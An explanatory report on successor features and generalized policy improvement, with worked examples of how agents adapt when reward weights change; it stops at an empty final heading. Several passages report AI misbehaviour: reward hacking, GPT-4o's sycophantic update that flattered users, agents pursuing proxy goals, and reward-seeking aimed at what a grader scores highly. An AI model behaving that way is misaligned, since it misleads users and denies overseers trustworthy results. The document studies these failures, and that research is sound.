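# Successor features and what agents learn when reward weights change

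## Background: rewards as weighted features

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent acts in some environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and learns to choose actions that bring higher total reward. In practice designers revise the rule that produces the reward, sometimes in the middle of training, although textbooks usually treat it as fixed. For example, they may close a loophole or decide that brevity should count for more. An agent that learned under one rule then has to act under another, and how well it does depends on what it stored while learning under the first. Successor features were developed to address this problem by keeping predictions about the world separate from the scoring rule.

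### States, actions and values

At each step the agent is in a state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities, called the dynamics, that depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy, π, assigns to each state either an action or a probability for each action. The states, actions and dynamics, together with a reward and a discount factor, make up a Markov decision process.

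The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the rewards from now on are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and the agent's objective is to make this sum as large as possible on average. With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later than another counts for about a third as much.

A value function predicts the return. This report mostly uses the action-value function, Q^π(s, a), which is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. Once the agent has these values for its current policy, it can build a new policy that takes the action with the highest Q^π in each state. Richard Bellman proved that the new policy does at least as well as the old one from every state. Taking the higher-valued action once and then returning to π cannot lower the expected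 return, and the same argument applies at each later state. The agent then computes the new policy's values and improves it again. Under certain conditions, this loop ends at a policy that no other policy beats.

Every number in the loop depends on the reward, though, so if the reward changes, the stored values are wrong even if the rest of the environment stays the same.

### Splitting the reward into features and weights

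Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a reward with two parts. The first is a list of features, φ, each a measurable property of a single step, such as "picked up a red object". The second is a list of reward weights, w, with one number per feature. The reward for a step is the weighted sum

r = φ·w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φ_d w_d

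where d is the number of features. A task is one setting of w in an otherwise unchanged environment.

Their example is an animal that is sometimes hungry and sometimes thirsty. Suppose it is at a fork in a path, where going left reaches berries on the second step and going right reaches a stream on the third. The features are "ate food" and "drank water", each equal to 1 on a step where that happens and 0 otherwise. The weights might be 1 for food and 0.2 for water on a hungry day, and 0.2 for food and 1 for water on a thirsty day. Suppose also that γ is 0.9 and the outing ends when the animal has eaten or drunk. On the hungry day, going left is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and going right is worth 0.81 × 0.2, or about 0.16. On the thirsty day, left is worth 0.18 and right is worth 0.81, so the best action changes from left to right.

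In that calculation, the discounted amount of food to the left is still 0.9 on both days, and the discounted amount of water to the right is still 0.81. The weights changed, because a drink is now worth more, but the features and the dynamics stayed fixed, because the paths are the same length and the stream is in the same place. If a landslide blocked the right-hand path, the dynamics would change, and the animal would have to learn something new about the world. Another of Barreto and colleagues' examples is a business that makes the same goods every month and sells them at prices that change, as the animal's weights do.

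The formula can represent any single reward, because the reward itself can be a feature with a weight of 1. It becomes restrictive when one fixed list of features has to serve many rewards. For example, if an animal values berries only after it has drunk, no weights on "ate food" and "drank water" can express its reward, and the list would need another feature for the combination. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual fallback, which is to choose the weights that minimise the average squared gap between φ·w and the true reward. The agent then optimises this approximation, so its objective omits whatever the features cannot express.

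### Why the reward moves during AI training

When the agent is a language model, the policy is the model and the actions are the text it writes and the commands it runs. The reward comes from automatic tests, other language models acting as judges, or a reward model, which is a network trained on human ratings to predict which answers people prefer. In the standard setup, the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains, which "provides a stationary reward objective" (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026), but much recent training does not follow this setup.

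The nearest thing to φ·w in current practice is the rubric, a list of written criteria that a judge model marks one at a time. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes research reports. The judge gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is the weighted sum of these marks divided by the total of the positive weights. The marks are features and the criterion weights are w, though every feature stays at zero until the report is finished. At each training step, another model reads a batch of answers and writes new criteria, some rewarding strengths and others penalising flaws such as copying sources word for word to raise the citation score. The procedure then deletes any criteria written during training on which all the answers score alike, and keeps a fixed number of the rest, choosing those that separate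 the answers best. Another set of criteria, written before training, stays in use throughout.

In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) change less at a time, replacing a criterion only once every sampled answer gets full marks on it. By then the criterion no longer affects learning, because the training algorithm compares answers to the same prompt, and a mark they all share cancels out. On a test of writing video scripts, their best version scored 3.82 points out of 100 higher than training with fixed rubrics. *EvoRubrics* (2026) notes that fixed criteria may also be so strict early in training that every answer scores low, which again leaves little to learn from. Developers therefore have reason to keep revising rubrics, but *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists drawbacks, including feedback loops between rubric and policy and a gradual drift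 in what the criteria measure.

Strictly speaking, a replacement criterion is a new feature, not a new weight. It can be treated as a change of weights if φ already lists every criterion that training will ever use. Retiring a criterion then sets its weight to zero, and introducing one raises its weight from zero. Nobody can write that list in advance, which is a difficulty for this method because its predictions have to be learned before the weights are known.

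Reward weights sometimes change during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained on the sum of separate rewards for reasoning, general helpfulness and sticking to one language. DeepSeek added the preference-based part only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores in ways the designers did not intend.

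Weights also shift between versions of a product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. The episode is good evidence that relative weights shape behaviour, but because each update involves new post-training, it provides little evidence about what one agent keeps when its weights change partway through training.

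Other revisions fit the linear model less well. During a single training run, Zarov, Course and colleagues (*Avalon-M1*, 2026) merged 305 fixes into 114 repositories of training environments, after audits every one to three days. One coding environment had left the correct solution in the project's version history, where an agent could look it up. Removing the solution alters what the agent's actions can achieve, so it changes the dynamics rather than w.

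Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives a reason not to use a weighted sum for some rewards. In one audit, 87.8% of the responses that broke the company's safety policy still got reward-model scores of 3 or more, so averaging could give an unsafe answer a fairly high total. Microsoft AI therefore gives any such answer the minimum reward, however good it is otherwise. For some other prompts, a less important reward counts only when all the sampled answers tie on a more important one. The safety rule could be treated as another feature, but the tie-breaking rule could not, because it depends on the other answers and φ describes only one. φ·w is close to a literal description of how developers compute rubric rewards, but it is an idealisation for the rest of the training mix.

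### What an old reward can leave behind

Suppose the animal has been hungry for many days and then wakes up thirsty. It may still know where the berries and the stream are, in that it can predict where each turn leads. It may also still be good at getting to the berries. This knowledge and skill are useful under the new weights. But the animal may also set off for the berries even though it now needs water. This suggests a leftover goal, which is now a liability. I mean "goal" in the thin sense that the animal's behaviour serves getting berries whatever the current weights are.

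Tian and colleagues found that their model largely kept satisfying earlier requirements after the rubric shifted to other criteria. The model may still have treated those requirements as worth pursuing, or it may have acquired good habits that it had no reason to drop under the later rubric. Its behavior fits both explanations, and separating them requires a situation in which the old requirement and the new reward conflict.

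In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give working definitions of capabilities and goals based only on behaviour. A model is capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well with little tuning compared with learning from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as doing the corresponding task well without any tuning. These definitions don't require the model to represent the goal internally, so whether a trained network contains anything like the reward weights w is a separate question.

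### Proxies and goal misgeneralization

A proxy is something an agent pursues because it coincided with reward in training, though it is not what the reward was meant to measure. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple platform game whose only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents got past enemies and obstacles as competently as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

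The features "touched the coin" and "reached the right-hand end" were either both 1 or both 0 on every training step, so a weight of 10 on the coin and 0 on the end gives exactly the same training rewards as 0 and 10, or 5 and 5. These weightings can't be distinguished using the training rewards, and which one the agent's behaviour comes to match depends on what the network learns most easily. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Heading for the tall wall at the end of the level would look much the same as heading right, so Langosco and colleagues ran further tests before describing the proxy as "move right".

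Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts it with capability misgeneralization, in which the policy acts incompetently outside its training conditions. Langosco and colleagues formalise the distinction by comparing two explanations of the agent's behaviour, that it was optimising some reward or that it was running a fixed routine with no reward behind it. They count a case as goal misgeneralization if the agent scores badly in the new setting and its behaviour is more probable under the reward explanation. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must have been capable of achieving the intended goal in that setting.

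This can happen even when the reward is correct, as it was in CoinRun. The reward in the GPT-4o update was faulty, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and different weights would have helped. A proxy also doesn't have to be one of the rewarded features. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on a grid where it gained a point for each apple, lost a point for each collision with a monster, and got nothing for collecting shields, which protect against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after most of the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced stretches without monsters and did not make this mistake.

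*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a biased model of the reward. Improving its model of the world does not correct the bias, and can lead to worse outcomes because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

In both of these experiments, the reward stayed the same throughout training. When the reward changes, a feature that correlated with it before may no longer do so, which might weaken some proxies while leaving others untouched. How far can an agent's knowledge of the world be separated from its reward weights, so that it acts well as soon as it gets a new w? And what does an agent learn if, like the language models above, it isn't built with that separation? It might follow the latest reward, retain whatever the successive rewards had in common, or turn to reward-seeking, which means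 choosing actions by predicting what the grader will score highly.

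## How successor features separate prediction from reward weights

Successor features grew out of the successor representation, which Dayan (1993) described in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. Dayan argued that an agent should treat two states as alike when similar states tend to follow them. The successor representation gives each state a row of numbers, one for every state in the environment. Each number is the expected discounted count of visits to the corresponding state from now on, if the agent follows its policy π. A visit now counts as 1, and the discount factor γ shrinks later visits just as it shrinks later rewards.

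Suppose a corridor runs through rooms A, B and C to an exit, the policy always walks forward, and γ is 0.9. The row for A is then 1, 0.9, 0.81. If leaving room C pays 10, A is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If leaving room B pays 10 instead, A is worth 9, and the row is the same as before. In general,

V^π(s) = Σ M^π(s, s′) R(s′)

where V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under π, M^π(s, s′) is the count of visits to s′ starting from s, R(s′) is the average reward for a step taken from s′, and the sum runs over all states s′. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, describe this as a rearrangement of the usual calculation. The agent adds up the visits first and brings in the rewards afterwards.

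The counts depend on how the agent moves. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) gives an example maze in which the count for one square on the way to the goal is 0.16 if the agent wanders at random and 0.66 if it takes the shortest path.

The table also gets big. An environment with 10,000 states needs 100 million entries, most of them for states that never give a reward. Successor features shrink the table by counting features instead of states. With two features, the agent needs only two numbers for each state and action. If φ has one entry per state, equal to 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise, the two methods are the same.

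### Deriving Q = ψ·w

Write φ(1), φ(2), φ(3) and so on for the lists of features on the first, second and third steps from now, and E for the average over everything that could happen if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. Barreto and colleagues start from the definition of the action value and rewrite it:

Q^π(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

= E[φ(1)·w + γφ(2)·w + γ²φ(3)·w + …]

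= E[φ(1) + γφ(2) + γ²φ(3) + …]·w

= ψ^π(s, a)·w

The second line replaces each reward with φ·w. The third moves w outside the average, which is valid because w is the same on every step and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The last line writes the remaining average as ψ, the successor features. Each entry of ψ is the expected discounted total of the corresponding feature. For the hungry and thirsty animal, ψ was (0.9, 0) for the left turn and (0, 0.81) for the right turn on both days.

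If the reward is not an exact weighted sum of the features, the second line does not hold and the error in Q can be large. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) gives the example of a reward that peaks when a feature is close to a preferred value, as comfort does with temperature.

ψ also satisfies a recursive equation. If s′ is the next state and a′ the action that π takes there, then

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ(1) + γψ^π(s′, a′)]

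The corresponding equation for action values is Q^π(s, a) = E[r₁ + γQ^π(s′, a′)], with the reward in place of the features. Each entry of ψ is an ordinary value function for a hypothetical task in which that feature is the only reward. Barreto and colleagues point out that, in principle, any reinforcement learning method can therefore compute ψ.

### A small environment

An example environment has two decision points, S and J, two features, and γ = 0.9. At S, "left" yields features (1.1, 0) and ends the episode, while "right" yields nothing and leads to J. At J, "up" yields (0, 1), "middle" yields (0.7, 0.7) and "down" yields (0.8, 0), and all three end the episode.

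Policy 1 is the best policy for w = (1, 0). At J it goes down, because down is worth 0.8 and the alternatives are worth 0.7 and 0. Going right from S is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Going left is worth 1.1, so at S the policy goes left. Policy 2 is the best policy for w = (0, 1). It goes up at J, and it goes right at S because right is worth 0.9 and left is worth 0.

The recursive equation gives ψ for both policies. Four of the five entries are the same under either policy because those actions end the episode immediately. After "right" at S, policy 1 takes "down", so ψ for "right" is 0.9 × (0.8, 0) = (0.72, 0). Policy 2 takes "up" instead, so ψ is 0.9 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.9).

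| State and action | ψ under policy 1 | ψ under policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| S, left | (1.1, 0) | (1.1, 0) |
| S, right | (0.72, 0) | (0, 0.9) |
| J, up | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| J, middle | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.7) |
| J, down | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0) |

Policy 1 never goes right from S. Its entry for "right" predicts what would happen if the agent went right once and then followed policy 1.

### Learning ψ and learning w

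An agent that doesn't know the dynamics has to learn ψ from experience. The usual method is temporal-difference learning, which corrects a prediction using the next prediction instead of waiting to see how everything turns out. After a step from s to s′ that showed features φ, the agent updates

ψ(s, a) ← ψ(s, a) + α[φ + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a)]

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5, the agent is learning about policy 1, it already has the correct entry for "down" at J, and its entry for "right" at S starts at (0, 0). Each time it tries going right, it closes half of the gap to (0.72, 0), so the entry becomes (0.36, 0), then (0.54, 0), then (0.63, 0). The bracket holds one error per feature, where ordinary value learning has a single error. The reward does not appear anywhere in the update.

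With a neural network in place of a table, this procedure can oscillate or diverge. The target, φ + γψ(s′, a′), contains the network's own output, so it changes whenever the network does, but the standard update treats that output as a constant. In *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026) instead account for how adjusting the network changes both the prediction and the target. They prove that their method converges under stated conditions, and it got the highest final return in all five environments they tried. However, the proof covers versions that draw tasks at random, while the main experiments present tasks one after another.

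Learning w is easier because it requires no predictions about later steps. Each step gives the agent a list of features and a reward, and the agent fits the weights to these by ordinary regression. Suppose the agent doesn't know the weights and gets a reward of 0.55 for "left" at S. The features of that step are (1.1, 0), so w₁ must be 0.5. If the agent then gets 0.84 for "middle" at J, where the features are (0.7, 0.7), the first feature accounts for 0.35 of the reward, and the remaining 0.49 makes w₂ equal to 0.7.

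The agent needs varied experience to learn the weights. If it only took "middle", it would learn that the two weights add up to 1.2, but not the value of each. The same ambiguity made the coin and the end of the level indistinguishable in CoinRun. The regression also assumes that the agent already has suitable features; learning them is a separate problem.

### What happens when the reward changes

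The equation for ψ depends on the features, the dynamics, the discount factor and the policy, but not on the reward weights w. If only the weights change, every stored ψ is still a correct prediction, and the agent only has to estimate the new w by regression. If the designer provides the new weights, the agent can skip the regression. The dot product of each ψ with the new w then gives the value of the old policy under the new reward.

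Suppose an agent has learned ψ for policy 2 and has been acting on w = (0, 1) when the weights switch to (1, 0). At S, "left" is now worth 1.1 and "right" is worth 0. At J, "down" has the highest value, 0.8. By taking the highest-valued action in each state, the agent immediately behaves optimally for the new reward, without learning anything more about the environment. An agent that had stored only action values would have 0 for "left" and 0.9 for "right", and could not tell from them that "left" yields a lot of the first feature.

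### One ψ describes one policy

In the reverse case, an agent has learned ψ for policy 1 under w = (1, 0), and the weights switch to (0, 1). At S, "left" is worth 0 and "right" is worth (0.72, 0)·(0, 1) = 0. The agent therefore rates the two actions equally, although going right and then up would earn 0.9.

The agent's predictions are all correct. Policy 1 goes down at J and collects none of the second feature, so going right and then following policy 1 is worth nothing under the new reward. If someone placed the agent at J, it would go up, because its table contains the entry (0, 1) for "up". But that entry doesn't affect the choice at S until the agent relearns ψ for "right". An old reward can therefore still affect behaviour through the policy whose features ψ predicts, even when the agent has exactly the right new weights.

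Re-weighting ψ gives the value of an existing policy under a new reward. Finding the best policy is a different problem, and the algebra that separated out w does not work for it. Russek and colleagues locate the obstacle in the maximum. The best achievable value of going right from S is

0.9 × max(w₂, 0.7w₁ + 0.7w₂, 0.8w₁)

with one term for each action at J. Which term is largest depends on w, so no single pair of numbers multiplied by w gives the right answer everywhere. With w = (1, 1), the largest is the middle one, and going right is worth 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26. Policy 1's ψ puts it at 0.72 and policy 2's at 0.9. Both are below the 1.1 for going left, so an agent with either ψ goes the wrong way.

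The agent can recover by relearning. Under w = (1, 1) it would already choose "middle" at J. Once it updates ψ for "right" to reflect that choice, ψ becomes 0.9 × (0.7, 0.7) = (0.63, 0.63), which is worth 1.26, and the agent switches to going right. This is the usual loop of evaluating and improving a policy, but from a better starting point. To make the update from experience, however, the agent has to go right at least occasionally while its estimates still rank left higher.

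In *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) tested how much that starting point helps. Their agents crossed a 10-by-10 grid to reach a goal square worth 1 point. Moving the goal changes the reward but not the dynamics. When the start and goal shifted by one square every 400 episodes, an agent with successor features lost much less performance at each shift than one that learned action values directly. That comparison was a little uneven, because the researchers reset the first agent's w to zero at each shift while the other agent kept its outdated values. However, an agent that kept ψ and reset only w also did significantly better than one that reset both, so the stored predictions accounted for some of the advantage.

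The researchers then rotated the goal through the four corners of the grid every 100 episodes, with the start always in the opposite corner. The agent with successor features needed an average of 34.5 steps per episode, while the other agent needed 99.5. Both agents began each new goal by acting at random and explored less as they went on. This reduction in exploration mattered a great deal. When the researchers instead held the share of random actions at 30% throughout and changed the goal every 400 episodes, the agent with successor features learned the first goal but ran into the 200-step limit on the next one. When a goal like the first returned, the agent solved the task easily, using what it had learned at the start.

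Lehnert and colleagues conclude that the representation is "not transferrable between optimal policies" and is useful only as a starting point in the search for a new policy. They support this with an environment much like S and J, where changing the best action at a later state changes ψ at an earlier one. The error in ψ also swung between very low and high values as the corners rotated, even though the features and dynamics never changed. They attribute this partly to the agent relearning ψ for each new policy.

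They call successor features unsuitable for tasks with different best policies, which seems too strong given their own four-corners results. Carvalho and colleagues are more optimistic and expect the re-weighted values to be a good first guess in most cases. The S and J example suggests that how good the guess is depends on the old policy. Policy 2's ψ was all the agent needed when the weights changed to (1, 0), but policy 1's ψ was useless when they changed to (0, 1).

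A random policy is a middle case. If the agent picks among the three actions at J with equal probability, ψ for "right" at S is (0.45, 0.51). Re-weighting ψ gives the best action at S for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), because the random policy collects some of each feature. It still fails for (1, 1), where it gives "right" a value of 0.96 when the best is 1.26.

### Between model-free and model-based learning

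Reinforcement learning methods fall into two broad families. Model-free methods store action values or a policy, which lets them choose actions quickly, but what they store becomes outdated when the dynamics or reward change. Model-based methods store the one-step dynamics and the reward, and use them to calculate the consequences of each action. They can adapt to these changes, but they are slower and depend on a good model.

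An agent with successor features looks up its stored predictions, ψ, and needs only one multiplication by the reward weights, w, to turn them into values. But ψ records only how much of each feature the agent expects to encounter, not the route it takes. If a path closes, the agent has to relearn ψ for every state whose predictions depended on that path, because it can't correct the affected step alone.

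| What changes | Stored action values | Stored ψ and w | Planning with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward changes, and the old policy still passes through the places that matter | Relearn values | Update w | Update the reward and plan again |
| Reward changes, and the best route is one the old policy avoids | Relearn values | Update w and relearn ψ | Update the reward and plan again |
| Dynamics change | Relearn values | Relearn ψ | Update the dynamics and plan again |

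Russek and colleagues simulated all three situations in small mazes, using the successor representation. After exploring at random, an agent was placed on a new reward to learn about it, and could then immediately take the shortest path there from the start. When a barrier blocked a familiar route, the agent still walked up to the barrier. In the remaining test, the agent first learned to head for one reward from two starting points. The researchers then added a larger reward in a part of the maze that its policy led away from. The agent learned about the larger reward but still went for the smaller one. Giving it a correct model of the maze did not help as long as it computed its predicted visits from its old policy.

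Replay did help. Between decisions, the agent revisited remembered steps and updated its predictions as if it would take the best next action under the new reward. After 10,000 of these updates, it headed for the larger reward. The agent could therefore get the missing knowledge from old experience, but doing so took extra computation of the kind that re-weighting is supposed to avoid.

People may use something similar. In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) had 520 people learn routes through a virtual bar or apartment, then changed the rewards or the connections. Standard model-free learning, standard model-based learning and a mixture of the two all failed to explain the participants' choices. The researchers think people probably use a representation close to the successor representation of a random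 policy, although model-based learning that picks up rewards faster than connections might also explain the results.

While the reward stays fixed, separating ψ from w may have no visible effect. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, compare two linear learners, one that learns ψ and multiplies it by w and another that learns values directly. They prove that the two have identical value estimates at every step if the reward is exactly φ·w and they start from matching estimates, learn from the same experience, and use the same rule for the next action. In that setting, an observer could not tell from an agent's choices whether it stores ψ and w separately until w changes.

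Because successor features depend on a policy, one option is to store predictions for every policy. Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021) define an object that does this in *Successor Feature Sets*, and an agent can use it to find the best policy for any reward weights. They compute it for small environments with known dynamics and report that their implementation does not scale to large environments with unknown dynamics. Barreto and colleagues instead store ψ for a limited number of policies, and the agent chooses among them in each state.

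## Generalized policy improvement and the policies worth storing

An agent that has trained under several rewards has several policies, each with its own successor features ψ. When new reward weights w arrive, the agent can multiply every stored ψ by w and find out how well each old policy would do. It could then follow whichever old policy comes out best. Barreto and colleagues proposed a better use of the same numbers, which they call generalized policy improvement (GPI). In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy:

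π(s) = the action a that maximises max_i ψ^i(s, a)·w

Here ψ^i denotes the successor features of stored policy i, and max_i is the largest value across the policies. With one stored policy, this is the ordinary improvement step. With several, the agent compares their values again in every state, so it can rely on one policy's values now and another's a step later. It can also take an action that no stored policy would take.

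In the environment with decision points S and J, policy 1 goes left at S and collects (1.1, 0), and it would go down at J. Policy 2 goes right to J and then up. With weights (0.5, 1), "left" at S is worth 0.55. "Right" is worth 0.36 if the agent continues with policy 1 and 0.9 if it continues with policy 2, so an agent using GPI goes right. At J, "up" is worth 1, "middle" 1.05 and "down" 0.4, so the agent takes "middle", which neither policy would do. Its return from S is 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, the best possible, compared with 0.55 for policy 1 and 0.9 for policy 2.

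### The improvement guarantee

Barreto and colleagues prove that GPI never does worse than the best stored policy, apart from a penalty for errors in the stored values. If every stored value is within ε of the truth, then for every state s and action a

Q^π(s, a) ≥ max_i Q^i(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

where Q^π is the action value of the GPI policy and Q^i that of stored policy i, both under the new reward. The comparison is with the best stored policy for that state and action, which may be policy 1 in one state and policy 2 in another.

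The proof extends Bellman's argument for a single policy and first assumes that the values are exact. Suppose the agent takes some action and then follows whichever stored policy is best after it. If the agent instead makes one GPI choice in the next state before going back to a stored policy, its expected return can't fall. This is because the GPI choice has the highest value available in that state, so it is worth at least as much as any stored policy's action there. The same reasoning allows a second GPI choice, then a third, and so on. As the number of GPI choices grows, discounting shrinks the contribution of rewards after the last one towards zero, so the return approaches that of an agent that always uses GPI.

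If the values are off by up to ε, each GPI choice can lose up to (1 + γ)ε. The discounted sum of these losses is at most (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ), and the error in the starting estimate adds up to another ε. The total is 2ε/(1 − γ), the same bound as for ordinary policy improvement. With errors of up to 0.05, GPI could in principle fall 1 point short of the best stored policy when γ = 0.9, and 10 points short when γ = 0.99.

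This theorem holds for any set of policies whose values the agent knows, even without successor features or a reward of the form φ·w. But without ψ, the agent would have to evaluate every old policy again under the new reward, and Barreto and colleagues point out that it could use the same effort to improve a single policy instead. Successor features let the agent evaluate the old policies with very little computation, which is why the two ideas are used together.

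### How far GPI can fall short of the best policy

Matching the stored policies is not worth much if they are all poor for the new reward. Barreto and colleagues therefore also bound the distance from the optimum. Suppose each stored policy is the best one for some earlier weights w_j. For new weights w, the loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε)

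where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector that any step can produce, and min_j ‖w − w_j‖ is the distance from w to the nearest weights the agent has trained on.

The bound comes from comparing GPI with the policy trained on the nearest weights. On any one step, the old and new rewards differ by at most δ, which is φ_max times the distance between the weights. Over a discounted future, the difference adds up to at most δ/(1 − γ). Switching to the new reward can therefore raise the best achievable value by at most δ/(1 − γ) and lower the old policy's value by at most the same amount. The old policy is then at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below the new optimum, and GPI does at least as well as the old policy. Because the argument uses only the nearest policy, the bound doesn't account for any improvement from combining several.

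With weights (1, 1), GPI over policies 1 and 2 is suboptimal, just as using either policy's ψ alone was. Both stored values for "right" are too low, so the agent goes left and earns 1.1, which is 0.16 less than the 1.26 it would earn by going right and then taking "middle". The nearest trained weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are both at distance 1, and the longest feature vector has length 1.1, so the bound on the loss is 2/0.1 × 1.1 × 1 = 22. The best possible return is only 1.26, so this bound puts no useful limit on the loss. It is loose because it allows for a difference in reward on every step forever, while episodes here last at most two steps.

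The agent fails because it computes each value for "right" as if it will follow a stored policy afterwards. Neither policy would take "middle" at J, so no stored number reflects what "middle" is worth from S. GPI improves on the stored policies at the current step, but its estimates don't account for it improving on them again at the next.

For weights (1, k), the results are as follows.

| Weight k on the second feature | Best behaviour from S | GPI with policies 1 and 2 |
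|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.75 | Left | Left |
| 0.75 to 1.22 | Right, then middle | Left |
| 1.22 to 2.33 | Right, then middle | Right, then middle |
| Above 2.33 | Right, then up | Right, then up |

Two stored policies are enough for optimal behaviour except in the second row, where the loss reaches 0.3 just below k = 1.22. The agent goes left at (1, 1) because it has no policy for collecting both features. Its weights are exactly right, and it has a policy trained only on the second feature, but an observer might wrongly conclude that it still undervalued that feature, perhaps because of its earlier training on (1, 0).

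### Experiments with changing rewards

Barreto and colleagues tested GPI on an agent that moved through four rooms, collecting or avoiding 12 objects of three classes on its way to a goal. Every 20,000 steps, the researchers started a new task by drawing a new reward for each class at random between −1 and 1. They ran 250 tasks in a row and told the agent when the task changed. At each change, the agent stored its current ψ and began learning a new one, starting from a copy of the one it had just stored.

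Its average return was more than double that of policy reuse, an earlier method that picks one old policy for each episode and follows it some of the time. Policy reuse in turn got about twice the return of ordinary Q-learning, which stores only action values. In preliminary tests, Q-learning did significantly better when it reset its action values to small random numbers at every reward change than when it kept the old ones.

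Even a single ψ gives the agent reasonable first estimates on a new task, so successor features alone could have produced the advantage over policy reuse. To test this, the researchers ran the same agent without GPI. It started ahead of policy reuse, but the two eventually performed equally well, while the agent with GPI stayed ahead throughout. This is good evidence that combining the policies produced the lasting gain.

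In a second experiment, a simulated arm with two joints had to reach one of 12 targets, and the agent trained on only four of them. The features were the negated distances to all 12 targets, and the weights were 1 for the current target and 0 for the others. As the agent trained on one target, it also got better at reaching the rest, including the eight it never trained on. However, the agent had the features for those eight from the start, so it needed new behaviour but no new features. The experiment also shows a weakness of the distance bound. Any two of these weight vectors are √2 apart, so the bound is the same for an untrained target beside a trained one as for one on the far side of the arm.

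In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) moved the object-collecting task into a three-dimensional room that the agent saw only through first-person images. The room contained televisions, balls, hats and balloons, and each task set a reward for each type of object. To avoid designing features by hand, they used the rewards of a few base tasks as the features. Each entry of ψ is then the value of one base policy on one base task.

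On new tasks, the agent only had to estimate w, and it behaved well almost at once. Agents that learned each new task by reinforcement learning eventually caught up on some tasks and overtook it on others. A version that also learned a specialised policy for the new task, and added it to the policies that GPI chose among, did better than the rest on almost every task. GPI also handled tasks that penalised some objects, sometimes much better than the alternatives, although no base task penalised any.

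The 2018 paper also extends the guarantee to rewards that no weighted sum of the features can match. Let r be the true reward and r̂ a reward of the form φ·w that approximates it. The agent runs GPI on r̂, and its loss on r is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (max |r − r̂| + min_j max |r̂ − r_j| + ε)

where r_j is the reward for which stored policy j is best, and each inner max is the largest difference on any step. The new term, max |r − r̂|, measures what the features leave out.

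For the animal that values berries only after it has drunk, the reward for eating is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0, so even the best fixed weight is off by at least 0.5 on some steps. With γ = 0.9, this error alone adds at least 10 to the bound. The average squared error can be small even when the error on some steps is large, so a good fit doesn't guarantee a small bound.

In practice the damage can be much milder. Barreto and colleagues repeated the experiment with base tasks that could only represent rewards in which the third and fourth object types were worth the same, then tested the agent on tasks where those two types had different values. Performance dropped in some cases, but the overall effect was not strong.

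They also describe a case where GPI fails even though the features can represent every reward. Suppose every base task penalises one type of object and rewards nothing. The features can express the same rewards as before, because the weights only need to change sign. But the best policy for each base task is to stand still. If the agent stores only these policies and objects then become valuable, an agent using GPI will pick up an object one step away but never set off towards one across the room. So the agent needs suitable policies as well as suitable features, and the 2018 paper leaves open how to choose them.

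### Which policies to store

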